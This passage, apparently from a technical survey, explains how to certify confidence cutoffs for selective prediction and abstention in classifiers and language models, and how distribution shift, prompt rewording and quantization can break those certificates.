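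Their proof sketch filters the sample with each cutoff as though the cutoff had been fixed beforehand, but the search uses the labels from earlier tests to choose which cutoff to test next. Dividing δ by 13 accounts for the number of tests but does not clearly account for this dependence.

Testing cutoffs in a fixed order avoids both the division and the problem with the search:

1. List the cutoffs in an order chosen before seeing the calibration labels, usually from strictest to most lenient.
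2. Test each in turn, using the full δ every time.
3. Stop at the first cutoff whose upper bound exceeds the target.
4. Use the last cutoff that passed.

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why no correction is necessary. The procedure can't certify any unsafe cutoff, meaning one whose true error rate exceeds the target, without certifying the first unsafe cutoff in the list. The list and the true error rates determine which cutoff that is, so the calibration data don't affect it. This cutoff has at most a δ chance of passing, so the whole procedure has at most a δ chance of certifying an unsafe cutoff. *Learn then Test* (2021) adds that any order is valid, but some orders let the procedure certify more cutoffs than others.

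The table compares the procedures at 95% confidence. The third column gives the upper bound on the error rate when 10 of 500 accepted answers are wrong. The last column gives the number of accepted answers, all correct, needed to certify that a cutoff keeps the error rate at or below 1%.

| Procedure | δ for each test | Upper bound | Answers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 3.4% | 299 |
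| Any number of cutoffs, fixed order | 0.05 | 3.4% | 299 |
| Binary search with 13 tests | 0.0038 | 4.3% | 554 |
| 100 cutoffs, δ divided equally | 0.0005 | 5.0% | 757 |

Testing cutoffs in a fixed order can fail at the first step, because the strictest cutoffs accept very few answers. If the first cutoff accepts only 50 answers and the target error rate is 1%, the test fails even if all 50 are right. A designer can use a separate pilot sample to find a starting cutoff that accepts enough answers. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them.

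The proof for fixed-order testing requires stopping at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a preset list of cutoffs, each tested at δ/K. Their printed algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ, continues after failures, and keeps the most lenient cutoff that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but an unsafe cutoff can pass by luck after earlier ones have failed. Neither their theorem nor the fixed-order proof covers this version, so their test results are evidence of how it performs in practice, but the cutoffs it chose are not certified.

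### Two promises that sound alike

A system can promise that its answers will rarely be wrong, which limits selective risk. It can also promise that it will rarely answer a question wrongly, which limits the joint error rate, the share of all inputs that it answers and gets wrong. The two rates are related by

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{joint error rate}}{\text{coverage}}$$

If a system answers 20% of its inputs and has a joint error rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of all inputs are answered incorrectly, then 10% of its answers are wrong. Someone who takes "at most 2% errors" to mean 2% of the answers would underestimate their error rate by a factor of five.

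The joint error rate is easier to control because raising the cutoff cannot increase it. In the ten-input example from the first section, moving the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.93 raised selective risk from 25% to 33%, but the joint error rate stayed at 10%. A system can meet any joint target by abstaining more often, but there may be no cutoff that meets a given limit on selective risk.

In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) limits the joint rate for a digital assistant that stores responses to common requests. A small classifier identifies what the user wants. If the classifier is confident enough, the assistant reuses a stored response. Otherwise, it calls a large language model. On a set of 1,102 requests with a joint target of 10%, dividing δ among the candidate cutoffs gave 73.8% coverage, and testing them in a fixed order gave 94.0%. At 94.0%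 coverage, a joint limit of 10% allows at most 10.6% of the answers to be wrong, so it is nearly the same as a 10% limit on errors among the answers given.

They come apart on a second data set, where Basu had only 134 calibration examples. The best method reached 18.5% coverage at the same joint target, which would allow up to 54% of the stored responses it served to be wrong. That method borrows information from the larger data set to tighten the bound. (Its printed proof assumes that a betting weight is never negative, although the formula for the weight allows negative values.)

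### What the language-model methods of 2026 control

Conformal abstention uses conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer or say "I don't know". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that an earlier version by Yadkori and colleagues limits the joint error rate, which is the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, is more useful because a user can already see whether the model answered.

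Their own method chooses a cutoff that accepts at least a set share of questions, as in the percentile rule, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how many answers will be right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{right})\; P(\text{right})}{P(\text{answered})}$$

Conformal arguments give a lower bound for the first factor and an upper bound for the denominator. For P(right), Xu and colleagues use the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy. If a model gets 75 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 67%. So the result is an estimate of selective risk, although the paper presents it as a finite-sample guarantee. Across six data sets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right.

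The version of Dong and Shinnou's method that their theorem covers limits selective risk for the cutoff actually chosen, with probability 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues instead limit the average selective risk over the calibration sets that could produce the final cutoff. They begin with a strict cutoff, the anchor, and use separate data to certify that its error rate is well below the target. They then lower the cutoff by a limited number of calibration examples, so that the average would stay within the target even if every newly accepted answer were wrong.

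Suppose the target error rate is 20%, and the anchor accepts 60% of questions with 5% of those answers wrong, which is 3% of all questions. Ignoring sampling error, the system can accept up to another 11.25% of questions, because even if all of those answers were wrong, the error rate would be 14.25/71.25, or 20%.

A long response can contain dozens of claims, so the cutoff needs to apply to individual claims rather than to the whole response. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) keep the response but replace its uncertain claims with vaguer ones, such as a year of birth in place of an exact date. They measure risk as the share of claims that lack supporting evidence, which corresponds to selective risk. They also give a procedure for choosing a cutoff that meets a target risk with high probability.

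In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) plug estimated probabilities into Chow's rule, an approach that guarantees neither quantity. A right answer scores 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ, and an abstention 0. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − τ, so the system should answer when p exceeds τ. For a baseline estimate of p, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and fitted the result to 500 labeled examples. They also estimated p with a selector, a copy of the model with extra parameters trained on 8,000 labeled answers to recognize right ones.

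The table gives coverage and realized selective risk for three of these methods. The rows for Dong and Shinnou use the Clopper-Pearson bound, and those for Wang and colleagues use the less conservative of their two certified methods. Terven and colleagues averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA asks factual questions with short written answers.

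| Source | Model | Questions | Limit on selective risk | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20% | 97.0% | 19.2% |
| Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 20% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20% | 67.2% | 8.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 20% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
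| Terven and colleagues, baseline | Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | none | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Terven and colleagues, selector | Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | none | 30.9% | 14.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues' method rejected about a third of the questions, and its error rate was less than half the allowed limit. It rejects so many partly because it chooses the anchor with the widest safety margin. With a larger Qwen2.5 model, choosing the most lenient certified anchor instead raised coverage from 77.5% to 99.97%, with 16.0% of answers wrong. Procedures from *Learn then Test* also kept more answers than Wang and colleagues' method in 51 of 60 comparisons, while giving a high-probability guarantee for the chosen cutoff. On this evidence, a designer setting a single cutoff has little reason to prefer Wang and colleagues' more elaborate method.

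The TriviaQA rows show how much the error rate depends on the definition of a right answer. Dong and Shinnou accepted a response if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, and the model got only 12.5% of all questions wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same data set without reference documents. When they used the uncorrected rule from their 20.8% example, 19.9% of answers were wrong even though the system answered only its most confident 35% of questions. Looser grading probably explains much of the gap. A certificate limits how often answers disagree with the grader, so a low certified error rate means less when the grading is lenient.

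A certification procedure may also find no cutoff that passes. It guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, it returns either no cutoff or a safe one. The guarantee does not cover how likely a cutoff is to be safe once the procedure has returned one. When a target is barely attainable, the calibration sets that pass tend to be those that happen to contain unusually few errors. When Dong and Shinnou tested the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, 86 of the 100 splits produced no cutoff. In the other 14, an average of 5.5% of answers were wrong.

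### Stating the cutoff in the prompt

These methods all apply the cutoff to a score, outside the model. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the cutoff in the prompt instead. The prompt states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, and instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below t. A model that estimated this probability accurately and followed the instruction would be applying Chow's rule.

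*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow a confidence cutoff, t, stated in the prompt, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher cutoff. Abstention therefore depended on the wording of the prompt and very little on the cutoff.

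For comparison, Moon made the models answer every question, asked them whether each answer was true, converted their replies to calibrated probabilities, and applied the cutoff to those probabilities. The table shows averages over the 12 models on 500 questions. The prompts for the second and third columns included the "I abstain" line.

| Cutoff t | Coverage, cutoff in prompt | Accuracy, cutoff in prompt | Coverage, external cutoff | Accuracy, external cutoff |
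|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Raising an external cutoff can't increase the number of answers accepted, so coverage falls as it should. At t = 0.5, the external cutoff earned clearly more points than the prompt, mostly because the models told to abstain refused many questions worth answering. At 0.75, the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison also favors the external cutoff because Moon calibrated the probabilities using labels from the same 500 questions, though never using an answer's own label to calibrate its probability. Calibration on a different question set was less reliable.

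Calibration made a large difference. When Moon applied a cutoff of 0.75 to the uncalibrated probabilities, the models earned 0.65 points per question, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by always abstaining. Chow's rule implies this result when scores overstate the true probability. Even the calibrated probabilities carried no formal guarantee on the error rate, and at a cutoff of 0.90 only 89% of the accepted answers were right.

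Training a model to follow the stated cutoff had limited benefit. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on prompts with two different cutoffs. At t = 0.75, a cutoff not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when the prompt also told it to keep the reply to a few words. A designer can't certify the behavior of such a system without also fixing the exact prompt.

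These results may not hold for the largest models. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models that abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.90 all four scored worse than a system that always abstained.

### Novel inputs void the certificate

The binomial calculation assumes that deployed inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose a classifier has a certified selective risk of 2% on familiar inputs, and its actual error rate is at that limit. The cutoff rejects 5% of familiar inputs. In deployment, 5% of inputs are novel, the system misses 60% of them, and every answer to a novel input is wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs:

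| | Inputs | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 9,025 | 181 |
| Novel | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,325 | 481 |

The error rate among the answers is 481/9,325, or about 5.2%. The certificate is still correct for the familiar inputs, but novel inputs account for most of the errors. Even a classifier that never made a mistake on familiar inputs would have an error rate of 300/9,325, or 3.2%, so collecting more familiar labels could not bring the rate back to 2%.

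A guarantee on the joint error rate fails in the same way. The rate is 1.9% on familiar inputs alone but 4.8% when novel inputs are included.

The table shows selective risk for other shares of novel inputs and other missed-novelty rates, with the same 2% error rate and 5% false rejection rate on familiar inputs.

| Novel share of inputs | 20% missed | 60% missed | 90% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
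| 5% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 8.4% | 11.3% |

The designer cannot determine from familiar calibration data which cell applies. A language model may do better than a classifier with a fixed list of labels, because it can sometimes answer an unfamiliar question correctly. If half of its accepted answers to novel questions were right, the 5.2% would fall to 3.5%.

A designer can allow for novel inputs by certifying a stricter limit than the system needs, but this margin covers only a small share of them. If the error rate on familiar inputs were 1% and the two rejection rates stayed the same, overall selective risk would pass 2% once novel inputs made up more than about 1.6% of the total. The designer could instead calibrate on a labeled sample of the inputs the deployed system receives. The certificate would then cover novel inputs too, as long as their share and kind stayed the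 same.

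## How a cutoff drifts when deployment data change

A cutoff is a fixed number, but the scores compared with it depend on the inputs and the model. If either changes after calibration, the error rates at the same cutoff can change substantially. Many such changes also break the exchangeability that conformal guarantees assume.

In the earlier bell-curve example, familiar scores center at 4, and a cutoff of 2.355 rejects 5% of familiar inputs. If the mean familiar score falls to 3, the same cutoff rejects about 26%.

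The table starts with the scores of novel inputs centered at 2. The last column gives missed novelty after a designer moves the cutoff so that the system again rejects 5% of familiar inputs.

| Change | Familiar mean | Novel mean | False rejection | Missed novelty | Missed novelty, cutoff reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 5% | 36% | 36% |
| All scores fall | 3 | 1 | 26% | 9% | 36% |
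| All scores rise | 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 74% | 36% |
| Only familiar scores fall | 3 | 2 | 26% | 36% | 74% |
| Only novel scores rise | 4 | 3 | 5% | 74% | 74% |

### Misplaced cutoffs and lost ordering

When all the scores rise or fall by the same amount, the old cutoff is in the wrong place. Familiar inputs still score higher than novel ones as often as before, so moving the cutoff by that amount restores the original rates of rejecting familiar inputs and accepting novel ones.

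When only the familiar scores fall, they overlap more with the novel scores, and the AUROC drops from 92% to 76%. Lowering the cutoff to 1.355 brings false rejections back to 5%, but the share of novel inputs missed rises to 74%. Any other cutoff trades one kind of error for the other, because moving the cutoff can't change how well the scores rank familiar inputs above novel ones.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help much, since most rescaling keeps them in the same order. Temperature scaling can reorder some inputs, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100 in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and found that it left the quality of the selection largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the ranking.

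A designer without novel examples can't tell from the false rejection rate alone whether all scores have fallen or only the familiar ones. The rate is 26% in both cases, but a new cutoff fully repairs only the first.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the correct labels stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a camera ages or a hospital buys a new scanner. Degraded images usually give a classifier less information, so scores on familiar inputs tend to fall and false rejections rise. Selective risk often rises too, because the classifier makes more mistakes and some of them still score above the cutoff. Missed novelty could rise or fall, because images of novel objects are degraded too.

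In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran tests on a stream of images in which familiar and novel inputs had the same corruption. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and snow, all at the highest of five severity levels. The results below are for a network trained on ImageNet and are averaged over five novel data sets. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

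| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | Missed novelty, clean | Missed novelty, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| Maximum logit | 86.4% | 75.7% | 37.1% | 68.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 38.3% | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% | 79.2% | 97.8% |

The missed-novelty figures use the usual benchmark cutoff, which evaluators normally set from the test data, so the figures for corrupted images already include a form of recalibration. The increase for softmax, from 45% to 72%, is therefore evidence that its scores rank familiar images above novel ones less reliably. The metric doesn't measure how many familiar images a cutoff set on clean photographs would have rejected.

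The Mahalanobis score did worse than chance on corrupted images, meaning it usually rated novel images as more familiar than familiar ones. Several other scores that rely on stored information about the training images failed in the same way. Lee and colleagues suggest that this information no longer matched the corrupted inputs. But the AUROC of GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, rose from 57.3% to 77.4%. Comparing scores on clean data is therefore a poor way to predict which will work well on corrupted data.

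Familiar and novel images remained well separated in the network's feature space along a direction the researchers chose using the true labels. Their method estimates this direction from the incoming images instead, and it reached an AUROC of 89.1% on the corrupted data. However, half the images in each batch were novel, which gave the method far more to learn from than it would have if novel images were rare.

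Rabanser and Papernot studied covariate shift from the side of wrong answers. They compare a classifier with an imaginary one that makes the same predictions but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a is the accuracy over all inputs and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy among accepted answers is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

A classifier that is right 80% of the time could in principle answer 70% of inputs without an error. At 90% coverage, its best possible accuracy would be 80/90, or 89%. The selective classification gap is the difference between this limit and the accuracy the classifier achieves.

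On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap widened as the corruption became more severe. A shift between hospitals also contributed to the gap in a cancer-detection test on tissue images. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the confidence scores rank answers less well, because the gap also depends on accuracy. If a classifier with 95% accuracy abstains at random on 30% of its inputs, the gap is 5 percentage points. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 60%, the limit, which is the highest accuracy possible on the remaining 70% of inputs, becomes 60/70, or 86%. The gap grows to 26 points, even though the ranking is useless in both cases. The AUROC figures from Lee and colleagues don't have this problem, but they measure detection of novel inputs, not wrong answers.

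### Label shift and harder questions

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, changes the false rejection rate when some classes score lower than others. Suppose the cutoff of 2.355 rejects 2% of trucks and 17% of cats, and the calibration set is one-fifth cats and the rest trucks. The overall rate is 5%. If cats become 60% of familiar inputs, it rises to 11%, and if they disappear, it falls to 2%. Guarrera and colleagues tested a single ImageNet cutoff that rejected 27% of one class and none of another, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27%, depending on the mix of classes.

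If 1% of accepted truck answers and 6% of accepted cat answers are wrong, the same increase in cats also raises selective risk from 1.9% to 3.8%. Missed novelty doesn't change, because it depends only on novel inputs.

The same arithmetic applies to any groups that differ in difficulty. Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested it in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), using ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-choice school science questions. They chose cutoffs meant to keep the error rate among answers at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. The calibration questions were one third easy, one third medium and one third hard, while the test questions were 17% easy, one third medium and one half hard.

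They repeated the experiment 500 times with different random splits. The table gives the share of trials in which the test error exceeded 10%.

| Model | Same mix of questions | Harder mix | Harder mix, difficulty judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

In the third column, hard questions are those on which the model had low confidence, measured by the same score the cutoff uses, so the shift is tied directly to that score. The last column is a fairer test because hard questions are chosen using a different model's confidence. The cutoff still failed there in about a third of trials.

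The 47% figure overstates the failure. Qwen's error averaged 9.9% under the harder mix, so in many trials it only just exceeded the target. The rate without a shift is also high, at about twice the 5% that the method promises. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. More likely reasons are that they picked the most lenient of 100 candidate cutoffs without correcting for the number of tests, and that the measured test error varies by chance.

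Separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the failures under the harder mix to 0% for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. Much of the benefit of such methods comes from answering less often. The researchers also compared a more elaborate method with separate cutoffs against a single cutoff strict enough to answer the same share of questions (35% for Qwen). With either method, the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% error in 1% of trials. The original cutoff was therefore too lenient for the new mix, but the scores still ranked the questions well enough for a stricter cutoff to work.

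### Changes in the novel inputs

When the kind of novel input changes, the miss rate changes but the false rejection rate does not, as with the roadside and woodland cameras. In the bell-curve example, replacing novel inputs whose scores center at 0 with ones whose scores center at 2 raises the miss rate from 0.9% to 36%.

A difference as small as the color of an ink mark can affect how well a detector flags unfamiliar images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a classifier on skin lesions and tested whether detectors would flag photographs in which someone had marked the skin with ink. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembled the lesions, than for black ink. To rule out other differences between the images, they also recolored color charts that appeared in some photographs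 and repeated the tests. Most of the 40 detectors they studied performed significantly worse when the marks did not resemble the part of the image that the classifier relies on.

This contradicts the usual expectation that inputs less like the training data are easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to color varying along directions in which the network's features already vary widely, because the Mahalanobis score discounts differences in those directions. The drops were smaller for scores based on the classifier's output. If a clinic that used red pens switched to black ones, a system using the Mahalanobis score would probably miss more of the marked photographs, while its results on unmarked ones stayed the same.

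Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, found an even wider range in network security. A small neural network classified records of network connections as normal traffic or a known family of attack, and abstained if its highest softmax probability was below 0.5. For each of nine attack families in the UNSW-NB15 data set, Santillana trained the network without that family and then tested it on that family. The system abstained on 92% of one family, called "analysis", but on less than 3% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, so missed novelty ranged from 8% to 97% at the same cutoff. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, so some of the variation may come from retraining.

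A change in how often novel inputs arrive leaves both of those rates alone but moves selective risk, as in the previous section's calculations for different novel shares. Kind and frequency can also change together. A second data set, CIC-IDS2017, covers five days of network traffic, and the last day brought a wave of attacks that included port scans, a family missing from the earlier days. When Santillana mixed the days before dividing the data into training and test sets, the network separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly. With a split by day, its AUROC averaged 73%. Its stated probabilities also became unreliable. Their average distance from the observed frequencies was at most 0.001 with mixed days and about 0.4 with the split by day. (The paper's headline comparison starts from 0.04 instead, a figure that appears to come from UNSW-NB15.)

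### Changes to the model or the prompt

Scores can also change when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a team divides the logits by a temperature and uses the largest result as the score. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves every score. In the bell-curve example, familiar scores would then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the old cutoff of 2.355 would reject 76% of familiar inputs. Halving the cutoff as well would restore the original decisions.

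Changing the temperature has a less regular effect on softmax scores. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the maximum softmax probability from 0.936 to 0.736, so an input that passed a cutoff of 0.9 would fail it. A new temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence, so a new cutoff may not reproduce all the old decisions.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, can shift scores in either direction. An increase is plausible because Liu and colleagues observed that ordinary training tends to raise the energy score of its training data. If fine-tuning raised all the scores in the bell-curve example by one point, false rejections would fall to 0.4% and missed novelty would climb to 74%. This would look like an improvement on familiar data, which can show only the fall in false rejections.

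Rewording a prompt can be enough to invalidate a cutoff. Salem and colleagues chose a cutoff for Qwen3-4B on ARC with a default prompt, again targeting an error rate of at most 10%. They then kept that cutoff for two other prompts, one in a formal academic style and one that asked the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Coverage, old cutoff | Errors among answers, old cutoff | Coverage, new cutoff | Errors among answers, new cutoff |
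|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal prompt made little difference. With the reasoning prompt, the system answered fewer questions and got more of them wrong. Salem and colleagues explain that the prompt lowered the model's confidence even on answers it got right, which made the old cutoff too lenient.

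The number of wrong answers rose from about 63 to 137 per 1,000 questions. Lower confidence alone can't explain this, because it would only make the system abstain more. The model must also have made more mistakes, or given its mistakes higher confidence relative to its right answers. Recalibrating the cutoff brought the error rate back within the target, but the system then answered 36% of questions instead of 87%.

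Salem and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered Gemma's accuracy from 77.7% to 74.1% and its coverage from 29.4% to 5.8%. Because they recalibrated at each precision, the experiment doesn't measure how an old cutoff would have performed, but it suggests that a small loss of accuracy can come with a large change in the scores.

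### Moving a cutoff to another data set

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), was an early study of this problem in language models. They trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of those and questions from five other data sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. With softmax as the score, it could answer 48% of the mixture while keeping 80% accuracy on the questions it answered. A separate error predictor, trained with a small amount of data from a different unfamiliar source, raised this to 56%.

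Salem and colleagues chose a cutoff on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-choice academic questions, and applied it to the easier ARC questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of ARC with this cutoff, compared with 69.5% with a cutoff chosen on ARC itself. A model makes more mistakes at a given level of confidence on a hard data set, so keeping errors under 10% there requires a strict cutoff, which remains just as strict when applied to easier questions.

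For Llama, the main problem was a misplaced cutoff. Setting the cutoff with 100 labeled ARC questions and no MMLU-Pro data gave 55.9% coverage, and using 500 ARC questions gave 70.4%. Combining those 500 with the old MMLU-Pro examples gave only 41.7% coverage, because the old data kept the cutoff too strict.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions with the cutoff from MMLU-Pro. Salem and colleagues take this as a sign that these two models' scores shifted more between the data sets. A simpler explanation is that there was probably no working cutoff to transfer. Their other results show that both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong and that no useful cutoff met the 10% target there.

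A second pair of data sets, both with open-ended factual questions, raises a similar doubt. With a cutoff set on Natural Questions, the system answered no TriviaQA questions. It also answered none after calibration on 500 labeled TriviaQA questions, so the result gives little evidence about whether moving the cutoff was the cause. The researchers call such data sets incompatible for transfer.

Santillana tested whether any single softmax cutoff would work on two data sets, trying values from 0.05 to 0.99 on the attack families left out of training (nine in UNSW-NB15 and seven in CIC-IDS2017). The figures are averages over these families.

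| Data set | Cutoff | Abstained on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.99 | 97.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.50 | about 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.99 | 17.8% |

A cutoff of 0.99 caught nearly all the unseen attacks in one data set but fewer than a fifth in CIC-IDS2017. There, the network classified most unseen attacks with near certainty, usually as normal traffic. For five of the seven attack families, the median softmax probability was at least 0.999. Santillana concludes that no portable cutoff exists.

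That conclusion holds for the range tested, but the experiment, by one independent researcher, compares separately trained networks with different input features. It is evidence against copying a cutoff from one system to another. It doesn't test how one system drifts over time, or whether the percentile rule would transfer better if reapplied to each data set. The figures also leave out familiar traffic, so they don't show how many ordinary connections a cutoff of 0.99 would reject.

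Port scans in CIC-IDS2017 look like a case of lost ordering. The network has a second output that estimates the probability of an attack. When port scans were left out of training, this output had an AUROC of 43% for telling them from normal traffic, slightly worse than chance. Santillana attributes this to the data, which describe one connection at a time, while a scan shows up only as a pattern across many connections.

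### Needless abstention and confident error

Drift makes the system abstain needlessly when scores on familiar inputs fall but the answers remain mostly right, or when deployment inputs are easier than the calibration set. It makes the system give wrong answers confidently when scores rise without a matching rise in accuracy, when accuracy falls faster than scores, or when novel inputs begin to look more familiar. The reasoning prompt caused both problems, making the system abstain more and still give more wrong answers.

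Salem and colleagues produced both failures with the same model by swapping easy and hard ARC questions between calibration and testing. When they calibrated on hard questions and tested on easy ones, the system answered nothing, although a cutoff chosen on easy questions would have let it answer all of them with 0.8% error. When they calibrated on easy questions and tested on hard ones, with difficulty judged by another model, 23.3% of Qwen's answers were wrong, more than twice the limit.

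Needless abstention is easier to notice because it lowers coverage, which can be measured without labels. Suppose 5% of inputs in the bell-curve example are novel, with scores centered at 2. The system accepts 92% of all inputs. If every score falls by one point, coverage drops to 71%, which users would probably report within days. If only the novel scores rise by one point, the system misses 74% of novel inputs instead of 36%, but coverage rises only from 92% to 94%. A coverage alarm could easily fail to go off, and someone would have to check a sample of the accepted answers to find the change.

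## Which guarantees survive a shift

Conformal calibration and error certificates can still offer guarantees when familiar inputs shift, but how strong those guarantees are depends on what the designer knows about the shift. Below, P is the distribution of familiar inputs at calibration, and P′ is their distribution in deployment.

### With no assumption about the shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. A familiar score below the cutoff c is one such event, so

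$$P'(s < c) \;\le\; P(s < c) + d$$

where d is the distance between the old and new scores of familiar inputs. This is true of every cutoff. If the new input is independent of the calibration set, a limit of α on the false rejection rate therefore becomes α + d, whether the original guarantee was marginal or calibration-conditional.

In the bell-curve example, the mean familiar score falls from 4 to 3, so d is 2Φ(½) − 1, or 0.383. The false rejection rate can therefore rise from 5% to at most 43%, and it actually rises to 26%. The bound is loose because d is the difference between the two curves in the share of scores below 3.5, where that difference is largest, while the cutoff is at 2.355.

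To guarantee 5% after the shift, a designer would have to calibrate at 5% minus d. If d is five percentage points or more, only a system that never abstains has that guarantee. The designer must also know d, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities.

Abstention depends only on which side of the cutoff a score falls, so a smaller distance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is sufficient. It is the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below any one point. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a software update rounds them to two decimal places. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the rounded values had probability zero before the update. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.005, so the false rejection rate changes by at most half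 a percentage point. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives conformal bounds from this distance and gives a case where they can guarantee 90% coverage but total variation bounds cannot. For the two bell curves, the two distances are equal, so the bound stays at 43%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result. Imagine swapping the new input with the ith calibration example, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all n + 1 scores before and after the swap. The false rejection rate is then at most

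$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is now the distance between the ith calibration score and the new one. In the bell-curve example, 2d − d² is 0.62, which gives a limit of 67% instead of 43%. This limit is looser, but the theorem also covers calibration examples that depend on one another or that drifted during collection.

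The theorem uses scores because they can change much less than the inputs do. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every photograph, the old and new photographs are at distance 1, but a classifier that ignores the corner gives them the same scores.

Barber and colleagues also let the designer give older calibration examples less weight, with the weights fixed in advance. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance with each new example, and each example has 99% of the weight of the next. The added error is then at most two percentage points, compared with a limit of 100 points for 10,000 equally weighted examples. If the distribution instead changes once, abruptly, the limit with the same 99% weighting falls to 4.9 points after 300 new examples.

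The drawback is that these weights shrink the effective calibration set, so no p-value can be below about 1%, however many examples the designer has collected. But the guarantee still holds if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

Barber and colleagues tested fixed weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 85.2% of the time and weighted ones 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the data to restore exchangeability, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, so drift explains the shortfall.

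### When no kind of input becomes much more common

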